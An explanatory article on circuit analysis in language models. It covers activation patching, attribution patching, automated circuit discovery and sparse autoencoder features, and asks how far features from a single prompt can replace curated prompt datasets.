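# Sparse autoencoder features as a starting point for circuit analysis, and how far they can replace curated datasets

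## Background: circuits, interventions and learned features

Circuit analysis is a part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained neural networks. A circuit is a small set of connected model parts that researchers claim produces a particular behaviour, such as putting a verb in the plural after a plural subject. To find one, researchers usually write or generate a dataset of hundreds of prompts that show the behaviour, intervene on the model's parts, and keep the parts that matter across the whole dataset. Since 2024, some researchers have instead started with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a sum of a few features from a very large set. They look at which features are active on a single prompt and form a hypothesis about the circuit from those.

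### The transformer as a running sum

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For a given text, it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. Almost all current language models are transformers. In a transformer, each token starts as a vector (its embedding), successive layers alter that vector, and a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into logits.

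Circuit researchers mostly follow the description of this architecture that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues gave in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Each layer has an attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Each of these takes the current vector as its input and adds its output to that vector. The vector that accumulates in this way at every token position is the residual stream. After layer $L$ it equals

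$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} \left( A_k + M_k \right)$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding and $A_k$ and $M_k$ are the outputs of the attention layer and the MLP in layer $k$. The formula leaves out a normalisation step that rescales the stream before each part takes its input. For a fixed prompt, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that step roughly amounts to a reweighting of the terms.

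An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, each adding its own output to the stream. A head moves information from one token position to another. Its attention pattern determines which earlier positions it draws on, and a separate pair of matrices determines what it copies from them. An MLP processes each position separately. It expands the vector there into a larger set of hidden units, called neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron, and projects the result back. The output of any of these parts on a given input is called its activation.

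Circuit analysis is feasible because the residual stream is a sum. Apart from the last normalisation, the logits are a linear function of the final residual stream, so each head and each MLP adds its own contribution to the score of any token. GPT-2 Small, the OpenAI model used in many of the early studies, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and researchers can measure how much each of the 144 heads added to a particular token's score.

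A model's operations on an input form a graph, with parts of the model as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) defines a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. The nodes can be heads, whole MLPs, single neurons or learned directions, and much of what follows depends on that choice. The subgraph need not be the smallest one that works, and researchers seldom claim that it is.

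### Ablation, patching and the logit difference

Given the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", GPT-2 Small usually ranks "Mary", the sensible next word, above "John". Researchers usually measure this preference by the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 sentences of this kind, Wang and colleagues found a mean logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the correct name. The model ranked the correct name above the other 99.3% of the time, but gave it an average probability of only 49%, because many other words can follow "to".

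The simplest way to test whether a particular head matters for this result is ablation, which replaces the head's output with something uninformative to see how far the logit difference falls. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros. But zero is an arbitrary value, and later parts of the model may depend on the head's average output as a constant background. If they do, the drop shows only that the background is gone. Mean ablation uses the head's average output over a set of texts, which removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant, so the choice of texts matters. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names, because an average over the original sentences would have preserved the fact that one name occurs twice, and that fact is half the task. Resampled ablation uses the head's output on another actual input.

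Activation patching generalises this last idea. It needs a second prompt that differs from the first in one chosen respect. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, a write-up of work he began at the AI company Anthropic, uses "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bag to", where the sensible answer is now "John". The procedure has three runs:

1. Run the model on the first prompt (the clean one) and store its activations.
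2. Run it on the second prompt (the corrupted one) and record the logit difference, which is now negative.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation with the stored value from the clean run, and record how far the logit difference moves back towards "Mary".

The researcher then repeats the third run for every activation of interest. When Nanda did this for the residual stream at each layer and position, he found that the decisive information, about which name repeats, was at the second occurrence of a name in the early layers. It moved to the final token around layers 7 and 8. The experiment did not show what the model computes from this information.

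A patching result always reflects the difference between the two prompts. Nanda's two sentences are both in English, have the same grammar and call for a name, so the parts of the model that register those facts behave alike in both runs, and patching them changes little. This helps a researcher isolate one step, but it also means that the choice of prompts determines which parts patching can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, therefore advise trying several kinds of corrupted prompt.

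The direction of the patch also matters. Patching a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Patching a corrupted activation into the clean run, also called resampled ablation, tests whether the clean activation was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy case to show that the two tests can give very different results. If the output requires both part A and part B, breaking either one destroys the behaviour, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either part is enough on its own, restoring one brings the behaviour back fully, and breaking one has no effect. Real models contain something like the second arrangement. In GPT-2 Small, Wang and colleagues found backup heads that start copying the right name only when the heads that normally do so are disabled.

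Logit differences suit these measurements because contributions to the residual stream add up in logits but not in probabilities. A part that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Taking the difference also cancels the effect of any part that raises both names' logits equally. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend the measure partly because it also detects parts that make the correct answer less likely.

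The logit difference can still mislead. In the pair above, it runs from −x on the corrupted prompt to about +x on the clean one. A patch that merely destroyed the model's preference between the names would bring the difference to zero, which would look like a half-successful repair. Checking the two logits separately guards against this mistake. Results from a single prompt can also reflect quirks of that prompt. "John" is a more common word than "Mary", and Nanda reports that a fixed bias in GPT-2 Small raises its logit by about 1 relative to "Mary", against a total difference of about 3. Much of the purpose of a dataset is to average out such effects. Averaging over pairs with the names swapped removes this bias, and averaging over many sentences removes other quirks of the same sort.

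### Estimating many patches at once

Patching one activation requires one run of the model, so the compute needed for a full sweep grows in proportion to the number of parts, as Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) observe in *AtP*. A full sweep is practical for the heads of a small model, but not for single neurons or tens of thousands of learned directions at every token position.

The way round is an estimate from calculus. Let $m$ be the measure (the logit difference, say), $a$ an activation in the run under study, and $a^*$ the value that would replace it, whether from another prompt, an average or zero. Then

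$$m(a^*) - m(a) \approx (a^* - a) \cdot \nabla_a m$$

where $\nabla_a m$ is the gradient: the rate at which the measure changes as each component of $a$ changes, with the input fixed. The estimate multiplies the change in the activation by the slope of the measure and sums over components. The result is an attribution score. The saving comes from the fact that one backward pass, the routine by which networks compute gradients during training, yields the gradient for every activation in the model simultaneously. Two forward passes supply the values of $a$ and $a^*$, and after that each further patch costs a multiplication. For GPT-2 XL, with 48 layers and 1,200 heads, patching every head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. Nanda puts the speed-up at about 30,000 times.

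The estimate assumes that the model responds linearly between the two values, which works tolerably for small changes. In Nanda's comparison on GPT-2 Small, the estimates agreed well with real patches for the outputs of individual heads, but badly for the whole residual stream and the first MLP. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, also found that the estimate understated effects in the earliest layers. They got more accurate results by summing gradients at ten points between the two values, which takes more computation. Kramár and colleagues identify two kinds of failure in the simple estimate. In a search, missing a relevant part is worse than flagging an irrelevant one, because a real patch will expose the false alarm, but nobody goes back to test a part that scored near zero. Nanda presents the method as a way to generate hypotheses, which seems the right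 use for it.

### Why single neurons are hard to interpret

Heads and MLPs are coarse units. Neurons are finer, but in language models they rarely respond to only one kind of input. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes the convenient case, in which a neuron in an image classifier fires only for the colour red, or only for a curve facing left. In the small language model studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), however, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Learning that such a polysemantic neuron matters on some prompt tells a researcher little about what the model is doing there.

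The leading explanation is superposition. A space of $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular. If most properties of text are absent most of the time, a network can represent many more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction. The directions interfere slightly, but only on the rare occasions when several properties occur together. Each neuron then takes part in many directions. Toy networks show this behavior. One with two dimensions for five properties represented only the two most important when all five were frequently present, and stored additional ones when they were rare.

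Superposition remains a hypothesis in large language models, and the existence of polysemantic neurons does not prove it. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample with one on-off neuron and four equally likely, mutually exclusive properties, each with a different correct next token. The average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3 (about 0.8) if the neuron fires for only one property and ln 2 (about 0.7) if it fires for two, so training would favour the polysemantic neuron even though nothing is in superposition. Whether or not superposition is the cause, the neuron is often the wrong unit of analysis, and directions in activation space are worth trying instead.

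### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a method for finding such directions without specifying them in advance. It takes an activation vector $x$ from one place in the model and passes it through an encoder, which computes a long list of non-negative numbers:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e (x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, $W_e$ is a learned matrix, and $b_d$ and $b_e$ are learned constant offsets. The decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of learned directions $d_i$, each of length one:

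$$x = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i + \varepsilon(x)$$

The full set of directions is the dictionary. A feature is one entry in it, with its direction $d_i$ and its activation $f_i(x)$ on a given token. The last term, $\varepsilon(x)$, is the error term, the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. (A related network, the transcoder, imitates the computation of an MLP layer where an SAE only rewrites activations.)

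Training minimises the average of

$$\lVert \varepsilon(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

over a great many activations. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second penalises feature activity, with $\lambda$ setting the exchange rate. A large $\lambda$ leaves few features active on any token, so the sum is short enough to inspect, but more of the activation ends up in the error term. A small $\lambda$ does the opposite. The directions have a fixed length because otherwise the SAE could escape the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions, with no gain in sparsity.

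Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, which had been trained on The Pile, a large collection of general text. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features. Marks and colleagues trained SAEs throughout a six-layer model, Pythia-70M, and found that the error terms, the part of the activations the SAEs failed to reconstruct, accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance. Removing the residual stream's error terms severely hurt the model's performance on the task under study, so they kept the error terms in the analysis as separate nodes.

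Writing the activation as a sum lets researchers intervene on a feature as they would on any other component. They can set $f_i$ to zero or patch in its value from another prompt. The gradient estimate also applies, with an attribution score equal to the change in $f_i$ multiplied by $d_i \cdot \nabla_x m$. However, the training objective depends only on the activations and not on the model's output, so it doesn't guarantee that the model uses the features it learns to represent. Barez and colleagues reserve the word "feature" for structures that demonstrably affect behaviour. By that standard, a dictionary entry counts as a feature only once an intervention shows that the model depends on it, whatever label people give it after looking at the texts on which it fires.

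Dictionaries are attractive for circuit analysis because nobody has to choose a behaviour first. Marks and colleagues object that earlier fine-grained methods "demand that researchers begin with the answer", because they need curated data that already isolates the behaviour. A dictionary can be used on any prompt, including one that produced an unexpected output. But besides supplying examples, a curated dataset defines the behaviour, holds the rest of the sentence constant while one thing varies, and averages away accidents like the head start of "John". An SAE's training does none of this for any particular behaviour. The question is whether a dictionary trained once on general text can still replace a dataset built for one behaviour.

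## Finding a circuit from a dataset of contrasting prompts

Dataset-first circuit analysis starts from many curated prompts that show a chosen behaviour. The standard worked example is Wang and colleagues' study of GPT-2 Small. Their task was indirect object identification, which means completing sentences like the one about John, Mary and the bag. A simple rule for this task is to list the names so far, remove any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues asked whether the model implements something like this rule, and in which heads.

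### Templates and counterfactual prompts

The dataset comes from 15 sentence templates with slots for two names, a place and an object. Wang and colleagues filled the slots at random from 100 English first names and a short hand-made list of common words. Every word is a single token, so each position has the same role in all sentences from one template. Each template has two versions, one with the repeated name first in the opening clause and one with it second.

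Each sentence has a counterfactual with the same grammar but three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave the bag to". No name repeats, so neither of the first two names is the right answer. Wang and colleagues used these sentences to get both the activations for patching and the averages for mean ablation, which they took within each template.

### Path patching from the output backwards

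Ordinary activation patching measures everything a head does, including what it does by way of later heads. To find connections, Wang and colleagues needed the effect of one head on one particular later part, and they devised path patching to measure it. Given a sending head and a receiver, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on its counterfactual, and store all activations.
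2. Run the original again with the sender's output taken from the counterfactual and every other head fixed at its original output. Record the value that this would give the receiver.
3. Run the original once more, overwrite only the receiver with the recorded value, let everything after it respond, and measure the change in the logit difference.

Fixing the other heads in step 2 blocks every route through a third head. The MLPs are not fixed, so a route through an MLP counts as direct. Wang and colleagues averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

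Wang and colleagues started at the output, with the final residual stream as the receiver. Patching three heads in layers 9 and 10 caused a large drop in the logit difference, and patching two others caused a large rise. Patching doesn't explain what these heads do, so they ran further experiments. The first three heads attended strongly to "Mary". They also computed what each of the three would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these three the name mover heads. The other two heads lower the score of whatever name they attend to, possibly as a hedge against confident mistakes.

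A head that copies any name it attends to must get its direction from somewhere. Its attention pattern comes from matching a query vector at the current position against a key vector at each earlier one. When Wang and colleagues made the name movers' queries the receiver, four heads in layers 7 and 8 stood out. These attend from the final token to the second "John", and patching their connection to the name movers moved some of the name movers' attention back to the first "John". Another round of path patching led from these four to heads that detect the repetition. The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

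| Class | Heads | Attention | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | from the word after the first "John" back to "John" | marks that word as following "John" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | from the second "John" to the first | signals that the name repeats, and where |
| Induction | 4 | from the second "John" to the word after the first | gives the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | from the final token to the second "John" | turns the name movers away from "John" |
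| Name mover | 3 | from the final token to "Mary" | raises the score of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 2 | from the final token to "Mary" | lowers the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | varies | takes over if the name movers fail |

Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers to check that they had missed no copies. The logit difference fell by only 5%, which led them to the backup heads.

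### The positional signal

The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers in two ways: by passing on the name to avoid ("John") or the place to avoid (wherever "John" first stood). To separate these, Wang and colleagues built six datasets in which the name information was original, random or reversed and the position information was original or reversed. They then patched the S-inhibition heads' outputs from each dataset into the original run. The resulting logit differences fit a simple sum:

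$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\, S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, S_{\text{tok}}$$

Here $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 when the position information is original and −1 when it is reversed, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1, 0 or −1 when the name is original, random or reversed. Position therefore has more than twice the effect of the name.

Wang and colleagues said they had no complete answer to what "position" means here, but they expected it to be mostly relative position. Lengthening the openings without changing the distance between the two occurrences of "John" left the logit difference almost unchanged (3.57 against 3.56), so the signal doesn't depend on absolute position. The question is hard to settle with this dataset because the two names stand on either side of "and" in all 15 templates. Swapping them therefore changes their order, the distance to the later "John", and which name comes before "and"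 all at once. Researchers later returned to the question with SAEs.

### How much the circuit explains

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside it and left the MLPs intact. The average logit difference fell by 0.46 from 3.56, so the circuit's faithfulness, the share of the model's performance it retained, was 87%. This figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a smaller circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference.

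Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness, which removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checks that the two still agree. They agreed when the removed heads were a random selection or a whole class. But when the researchers searched for the sets of heads that produced the most disagreement, the two differed by up to 3.09, nearly the whole original effect. The circuit is missing something that the full model can use when those heads are removed. The sets that produced the most disagreement mixed heads from several classes, in no pattern that the researchers could interpret.

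A prediction based on the circuit was more accurate. If the model finds the answer by detecting repetition, repeating the right name as well should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", and the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated the wrong name, "John", instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors. They concede that someone could have thought of such examples without the circuit.

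### Automating the search

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) divides this kind of work into three steps. Researchers first choose a behaviour, along with a dataset and a measure of success. They then choose the units of the graph, and finally they patch repeatedly to remove everything unnecessary from it. The paper's algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), automates only the third step.

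ACDC takes as its input the model's graph, a set of prompts, a matching set of corrupted prompts and a threshold $\tau$. It works from the output back to the input. At each node it tries removing each incoming edge, by giving that edge the value it has on the corrupted prompt, and compares the resulting predictions with the full model's. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. If $G$ is the full graph, $H$ the current subgraph and $H'$ the subgraph without the edge, ACDC deletes the edge permanently when

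$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H') - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

The edges that survive are the proposed circuit. A lower $\tau$ keeps more of them.

On a task where GPT-2 Small must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. For indirect object identification, Conmy and colleagues used 50 prompts from a single template. The run took eight minutes and returned nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified, but it missed the negative name movers. At a much lower threshold, ACDC found those too, along with some heads that Wang and colleagues don't mention.

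Testing edges one at a time is slow. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the individual tests with the gradient estimate behind attribution patching. Edge attribution patching takes pairs of clean and corrupted prompts and a measure $m$ such as the logit difference. An edge from part $u$ to part $v$ gets the score

$$(z'_u - z_u) \cdot \nabla_v m$$

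where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, and $\nabla_v m$ is the gradient with respect to the input of $v$. The algorithm averages the scores over the pairs, ranks the edges by absolute value and returns the top $k$.

Syed and colleagues compared the method with ACDC on three tasks with published circuits. On two of them, its ranking separated the circuit's edges from the rest better than ACDC's did. Its scores were nonetheless inaccurate estimates of the effects of patching, and on a small model that completes Python documentation they correlated only weakly with the true effects ($R^2 = 0.27$). Syed and colleagues recommend using the method to discard most of the graph and then running ACDC on what remains.

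One cause of bad estimates is a gradient that happens to be zero at the clean prompt even though a larger change would matter. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, deal with this by taking gradients along the way from one prompt to the other. Their version, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, has the same inputs but averages over $K$ blends of the two prompts' embeddings, $x$ and $x'$:

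$$(z'_u - z_u) \cdot \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_v\, m\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{K}(x - x')\right)$$

Five blends were enough in practice. A greedy search then assembles a circuit of a chosen size from the scored edges. On six tasks in GPT-2 Small, the circuits were at least as faithful as those from the simpler method, although circuits based on real patches were sometimes more faithful than either.

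Hanna and colleagues also found that the two methods' circuits overlapped about equally well with reference circuits but differed in faithfulness. This counts against judging a method by how well its circuits match those people found by hand, as Conmy and Syed did. Both groups acknowledge that the hand-found circuits are imperfect. An algorithm that reproduces them could also reproduce their omissions, and a new behaviour has no published circuit to compare with.

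### What a dataset supplies, and what it costs

Somebody has to write the prompts before any of the three algorithms can start. Those prompts define the behaviour, isolate one contrast and average out the quirks of individual sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which uses SAE features, studies indirect object identification partly because the answer is a single token, which makes success easy to score, and because the templates vary along controlled dimensions. Templates can also generate more sentences than the search needs, so researchers can test a circuit on examples that weren't used to find it.

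Preparing the dataset takes considerable work. Someone must write templates whose words align token by token, choose a suitable counterfactual, and check that the model can perform the task at all. Automation has shortened only the patching. The behaviour must also be narrow and known in advance. Conmy and colleagues advise choosing a clearly defined behaviour, because a vague one would yield a mixture of circuits that is harder to interpret. These requirements favour tasks with one obvious right answer and exclude behaviours that nobody has noticed yet.

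The choice of counterfactual also affects the result. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on tiny transformers compiled from known programs, where the correct circuit is certain. It recovered the circuits perfectly with zero ablation but did poorly with corrupted prompts. On the Python documentation task, zeros gave far worse results than corrupted prompts. So no single replacement value suits every purpose, and a real language model has no known program against which to check the choice. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven well-known studies and found that no two were the same, and that small changes in how one ablates can alter a circuit's faithfulness score considerably. They argue that the task a circuit has to perform depends partly on the ablation used to test it. A score such as 87% therefore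 depends on the counterfactuals and the procedure as well as the circuit.

### Features as units, a dataset as the source

Wang and colleagues studied heads and used a dataset, but the unit of analysis (a head, a neuron or an SAE feature) can be chosen independently of the source of the hypothesis (a dataset or a single prompt). Nanda, for example, patched coarse units using only one pair of sentences. In the feature-first approach, researchers study features and form a hypothesis from those active on one or a few prompts. Evidence that features are better units than heads or neurons doesn't show that researchers can do without a dataset, and the best-known results on feature circuits come from work that used one.

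"Sparse Feature Circuits" (Marks et al.) mainly tests its method on subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. The prompts come in pairs that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". They cover four sentence structures, some with a distracting noun between the subject and the verb. The measure compares the model's probabilities for the two verb forms.

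Marks and colleagues treat every feature activation at every token position as a node in the model's graph, along with the error terms. A node's attribution score estimates how much the measure would change if the node took its value from the other prompt of the pair. An edge's score is a similar estimate for a single connection, and it also uses the rate at which the later node changes with the earlier one. They average both kinds of score over the dataset and keep the nodes and edges whose absolute scores exceed chosen thresholds.

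To test a circuit $C$, Marks and colleagues mean-ablate everything outside it and compute

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ the empty circuit, with every node ablated. On held-out sentences, fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, whereas half of it required around 1,500 neurons. Ablating only a few nodes from the feature circuits was enough to eliminate the behaviour, against hundreds of neurons.

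This comparison somewhat favors the features, because an error term is a whole vector and one such node can carry far more information than one neuron. Marks and colleagues therefore repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the error nodes for the MLPs and attention layers did less damage than removing the ones for the residual stream. They also measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards, since features in the earliest layers tend to respond to particular words, which may not recur in new sentences.

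A circuit small enough to annotate by hand explains much less. For agreement across a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers like"), Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until 86 nodes were left. Some features detect the subject's number and directly promote matching verbs, while others detect the end of the clause and carry the subject's number across the clause. The account makes sense, but the circuit's faithfulness is 0.21, so about four fifths of the effect comes from outside it.

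### Removing a bias from a classifier

Marks and colleagues also applied feature circuits to a classifier they trained on top of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. A classifier can therefore score perfectly by detecting gender alone, and no example in the data shows whether its designer intended it to detect profession or gender.

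Their technique, SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), first finds a feature circuit for the classifier's accuracy on this same data. There are no contrasting pairs here, so the score estimates the effect of setting each feature to zero. The circuit had 67 features. The researchers looked at the texts on which each one fires and the tokens it promotes, judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, and ablated those. They then tested the classifier on a balanced set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, where guessing would be right half the time:

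| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT removed nearly all of the dependence on gender without any labelled example that separated gender from profession. Choosing 55 features by their measured effect on gender in the balanced set gave the same accuracy on profession as choosing them by human judgement, so the human judgements were good. The technique was unworkable with neurons because the researchers could interpret almost none of them. These results are strong evidence for using features as the units of circuit analysis. However, finding the 67 features to sort still required a labelled dataset, and the people who sorted them knew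 which distinction they wanted to keep.

### Behaviours that nobody chose

Marks and colleagues also tried to find circuits without curated datasets. They automatically grouped passages from The Pile by similarities in the model's activations or gradients as it predicted the next token. They then used each group as a dataset and the probability of the actual next token as the metric. This produced thousands of circuits for behaviours that no person had specified.

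Some circuits showed that a cluster was less uniform than it looked. One cluster seemed to be about continuing a numbered sequence, such as predicting 4 after "A3 … A". Its circuit contained both general succession features and narrower ones that recognise a pattern like "A3 … A" and copy the 3. In another cluster, the model predicted "to" by two distinct mechanisms. A clustering algorithm can thus replace the person who chooses the behaviour, but it doesn't guarantee that each cluster contains only one behaviour. Marks and colleagues call evaluating these clusters and circuits an open problem.

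### Heads from discrete SAE codes

A method from the same year uses an SAE to look for heads. O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, start with positive examples, which require the circuit, and negative ones, which resemble them but have no correct answer. They train a small SAE on the outputs of GPT-2 Small's heads for only ten examples, five of each kind. For each head on each example they keep just the number of the most active feature, which serves as a code. A head's score is the share of its codes that occur only on positive examples:

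$$u_i = \frac{|P_i \setminus N_i|}{|P_i \cup N_i|}$$

where $P_i$ and $N_i$ are the sets of codes that head $i$ produces on positive and negative examples. Heads whose normalised score passes a threshold form the predicted circuit. A variant scores pairs of heads by the codes that occur together.

The process usually takes less than 15 seconds on GPT-2 Small. On the three tasks with published circuits, it matched those circuits better than ACDC did, except when scoring edges on the Python documentation task, and it found the negative name movers that ACDC tends to miss. But the method doesn't intervene on the model. A distinctive code shows that a head's output differs between the two kinds of prompt, and even a head with no effect on the answer could have one. The SAE also depends on the dataset far more than an ordinary SAE does, because O'Neill and Bui train a new one on each task's contrasting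 examples.

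## Finding candidate features from a single prompt

In March 2024, Joshua Batson, Brian Chen and Andy Jones proposed that an SAE trained once on general text could replace a curated dataset in the search for a circuit. They made the proposal in "Using Features For Easy Circuit Identification", a short note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a collection of preliminary results.

### A dictionary in place of a dataset

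Batson and colleagues want to avoid assembling a new dataset for each behaviour. They argue that a dictionary already captures "key aspects of the full data distribution, as processed by the model", so researchers can draw detailed hypotheses from a single text. Researchers can then learn what the parts involved do more generally by looking at the other features those parts act on.

Analyzing a single prompt with SAE features still relies on a great deal of data, but the data is general and later studies can reuse it. Training an SAE takes a vast amount of text, and researchers usually store the passages on which each feature is most active. If a feature matters on one prompt, those passages show many other contexts in which it was active. The researcher also doesn't have to guess the relevant categories, whereas someone collecting prompts about basketball players must already suspect that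 the model treats basketball players alike.

*The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from five organisations including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, distinguishes unsupervised methods, which can generate hypotheses, from supervised ones, which test a specific hypothesis. An SAE is unsupervised because nobody specifies its concepts in advance, whereas a supervised method such as a linear probe uses a simple classifier to detect a chosen property from a model's activations. The review argues for starting with unsupervised methods because the mechanisms inside models are often surprising and hard to guess. It compares this step to the cataloguing of finch beaks that helped inspire the theory of evolution.

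This division of labour is more modest than the 2024 proposal. Batson and colleagues also discuss generating hypotheses, but they call features an alternative to curating a dataset for each behaviour. Researchers use datasets to test hypotheses as well as to find them, and a good source of hypotheses replaces only the search.

### Scoring the features

Batson and colleagues' example is the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which their 18-layer model should complete with "basketball". They had an SAE for the residual stream at layer 9, halfway through the model, with about 256 times as many features as the stream has dimensions. To find the features that matter for the answer, they gave each one a score at the token "Jordan":

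$$\text{attr}_i = f_i(x)\; d_i \cdot \nabla_x m$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream at "Jordan" in layer 9, and $m$ is the logit of "basketball" minus the logit of "golf" at the final token. This is the attribution patching score with zero as the replacement value, so it estimates the effect of switching the feature off and requires no second prompt. Zero is a less arbitrary replacement for a feature than for an attention head, because a sparse feature is inactive on most tokens.

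An invented example shows why the score includes the gradient. Suppose that the residual stream has only two dimensions, that the gradient of the logit difference is (1, 0.2), and that three features are active at "Jordan":

| Feature | Activation $f_i$ | Direction $d_i$ | Slope $d_i \cdot \nabla_x m$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 9 | (0, 1) | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Basketball | 4 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.92 | 3.68 |
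| Golf | 2 | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.44 | −0.88 |

The slope is the change in the logit difference for each unit of activation. The surname feature is more than twice as active as the basketball feature, but it contributes only about half as much to the preference for "basketball". Ranking the features by activation would therefore put the one that contributes less first.

In real models too, the most active features can differ from the most influential ones. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that first appeared in 2024, Templeton and colleagues (2026) used the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". They scored features by how much they favored "Sacramento" over "Albany", then ablated every active feature in turn. Eight of the ten highest-scoring features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with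 only three of the ten most active features. A feature for California, which links Bryant to Sacramento, was among the five most influential but ranked 97th by activation. On this prompt and one other, the correlation with ablation effects was about 0.8 for the scores and 0.12 for the activations.

A correlation of 0.8 still leaves room for large errors on individual features, and thresholds in later layers can cause them. Suppose that a later neuron suppresses "basketball" unless the feature's activation $f$ reaches 3, so that

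$$m = 3 - \mathrm{ReLU}(3 - f)$$

At $f = 5$ the neuron is off, and changing the feature's activation slightly doesn't change $m$, so the slope is 0 and the score is 5 × 0 = 0. But switching the feature off turns the neuron back on and lowers $m$ from 3 to 0, so the whole preference for "basketball" depended on a feature with a score of zero.

A threshold can also inflate a score. If a later neuron promotes "basketball" only when $f$ exceeds 4, with $m = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(f - 4)$, the slope at $f = 5$ is 2 and the score is $5 \times 2 = 10$, but ablating the feature lowers $m$ by only 2. Ablating the top-ranked features would therefore reveal this mistake, but not the one in the previous example.

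Averaging the slope over the range from 0 to 5 gives 0.6 in the first case and 0.4 in the second. Multiplying these by 5 gives the correct effects of 3 and 2. Marks et al. and Hanna et al. used approximations of this kind, whereas Batson et al. used the simple gradient.

### From the basketball feature to the heads

For "Jordan", one feature clearly had the highest score. It was most active on texts containing basketball terms such as "layup", "half-court" and "point guard". Batson and colleagues then repeated the analysis for Babe Ruth and Serena Williams. The top feature for Ruth fired on texts about baseball teams, and the one for Williams fired on texts about professional tennis.

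Each of these features also works as a probe, so nobody has to train a classifier on labelled athletes to detect basketball. The basketball feature is active at "Jordan", so the model already represents the sport there by layer 9, several tokens before it has to output the sport's name.

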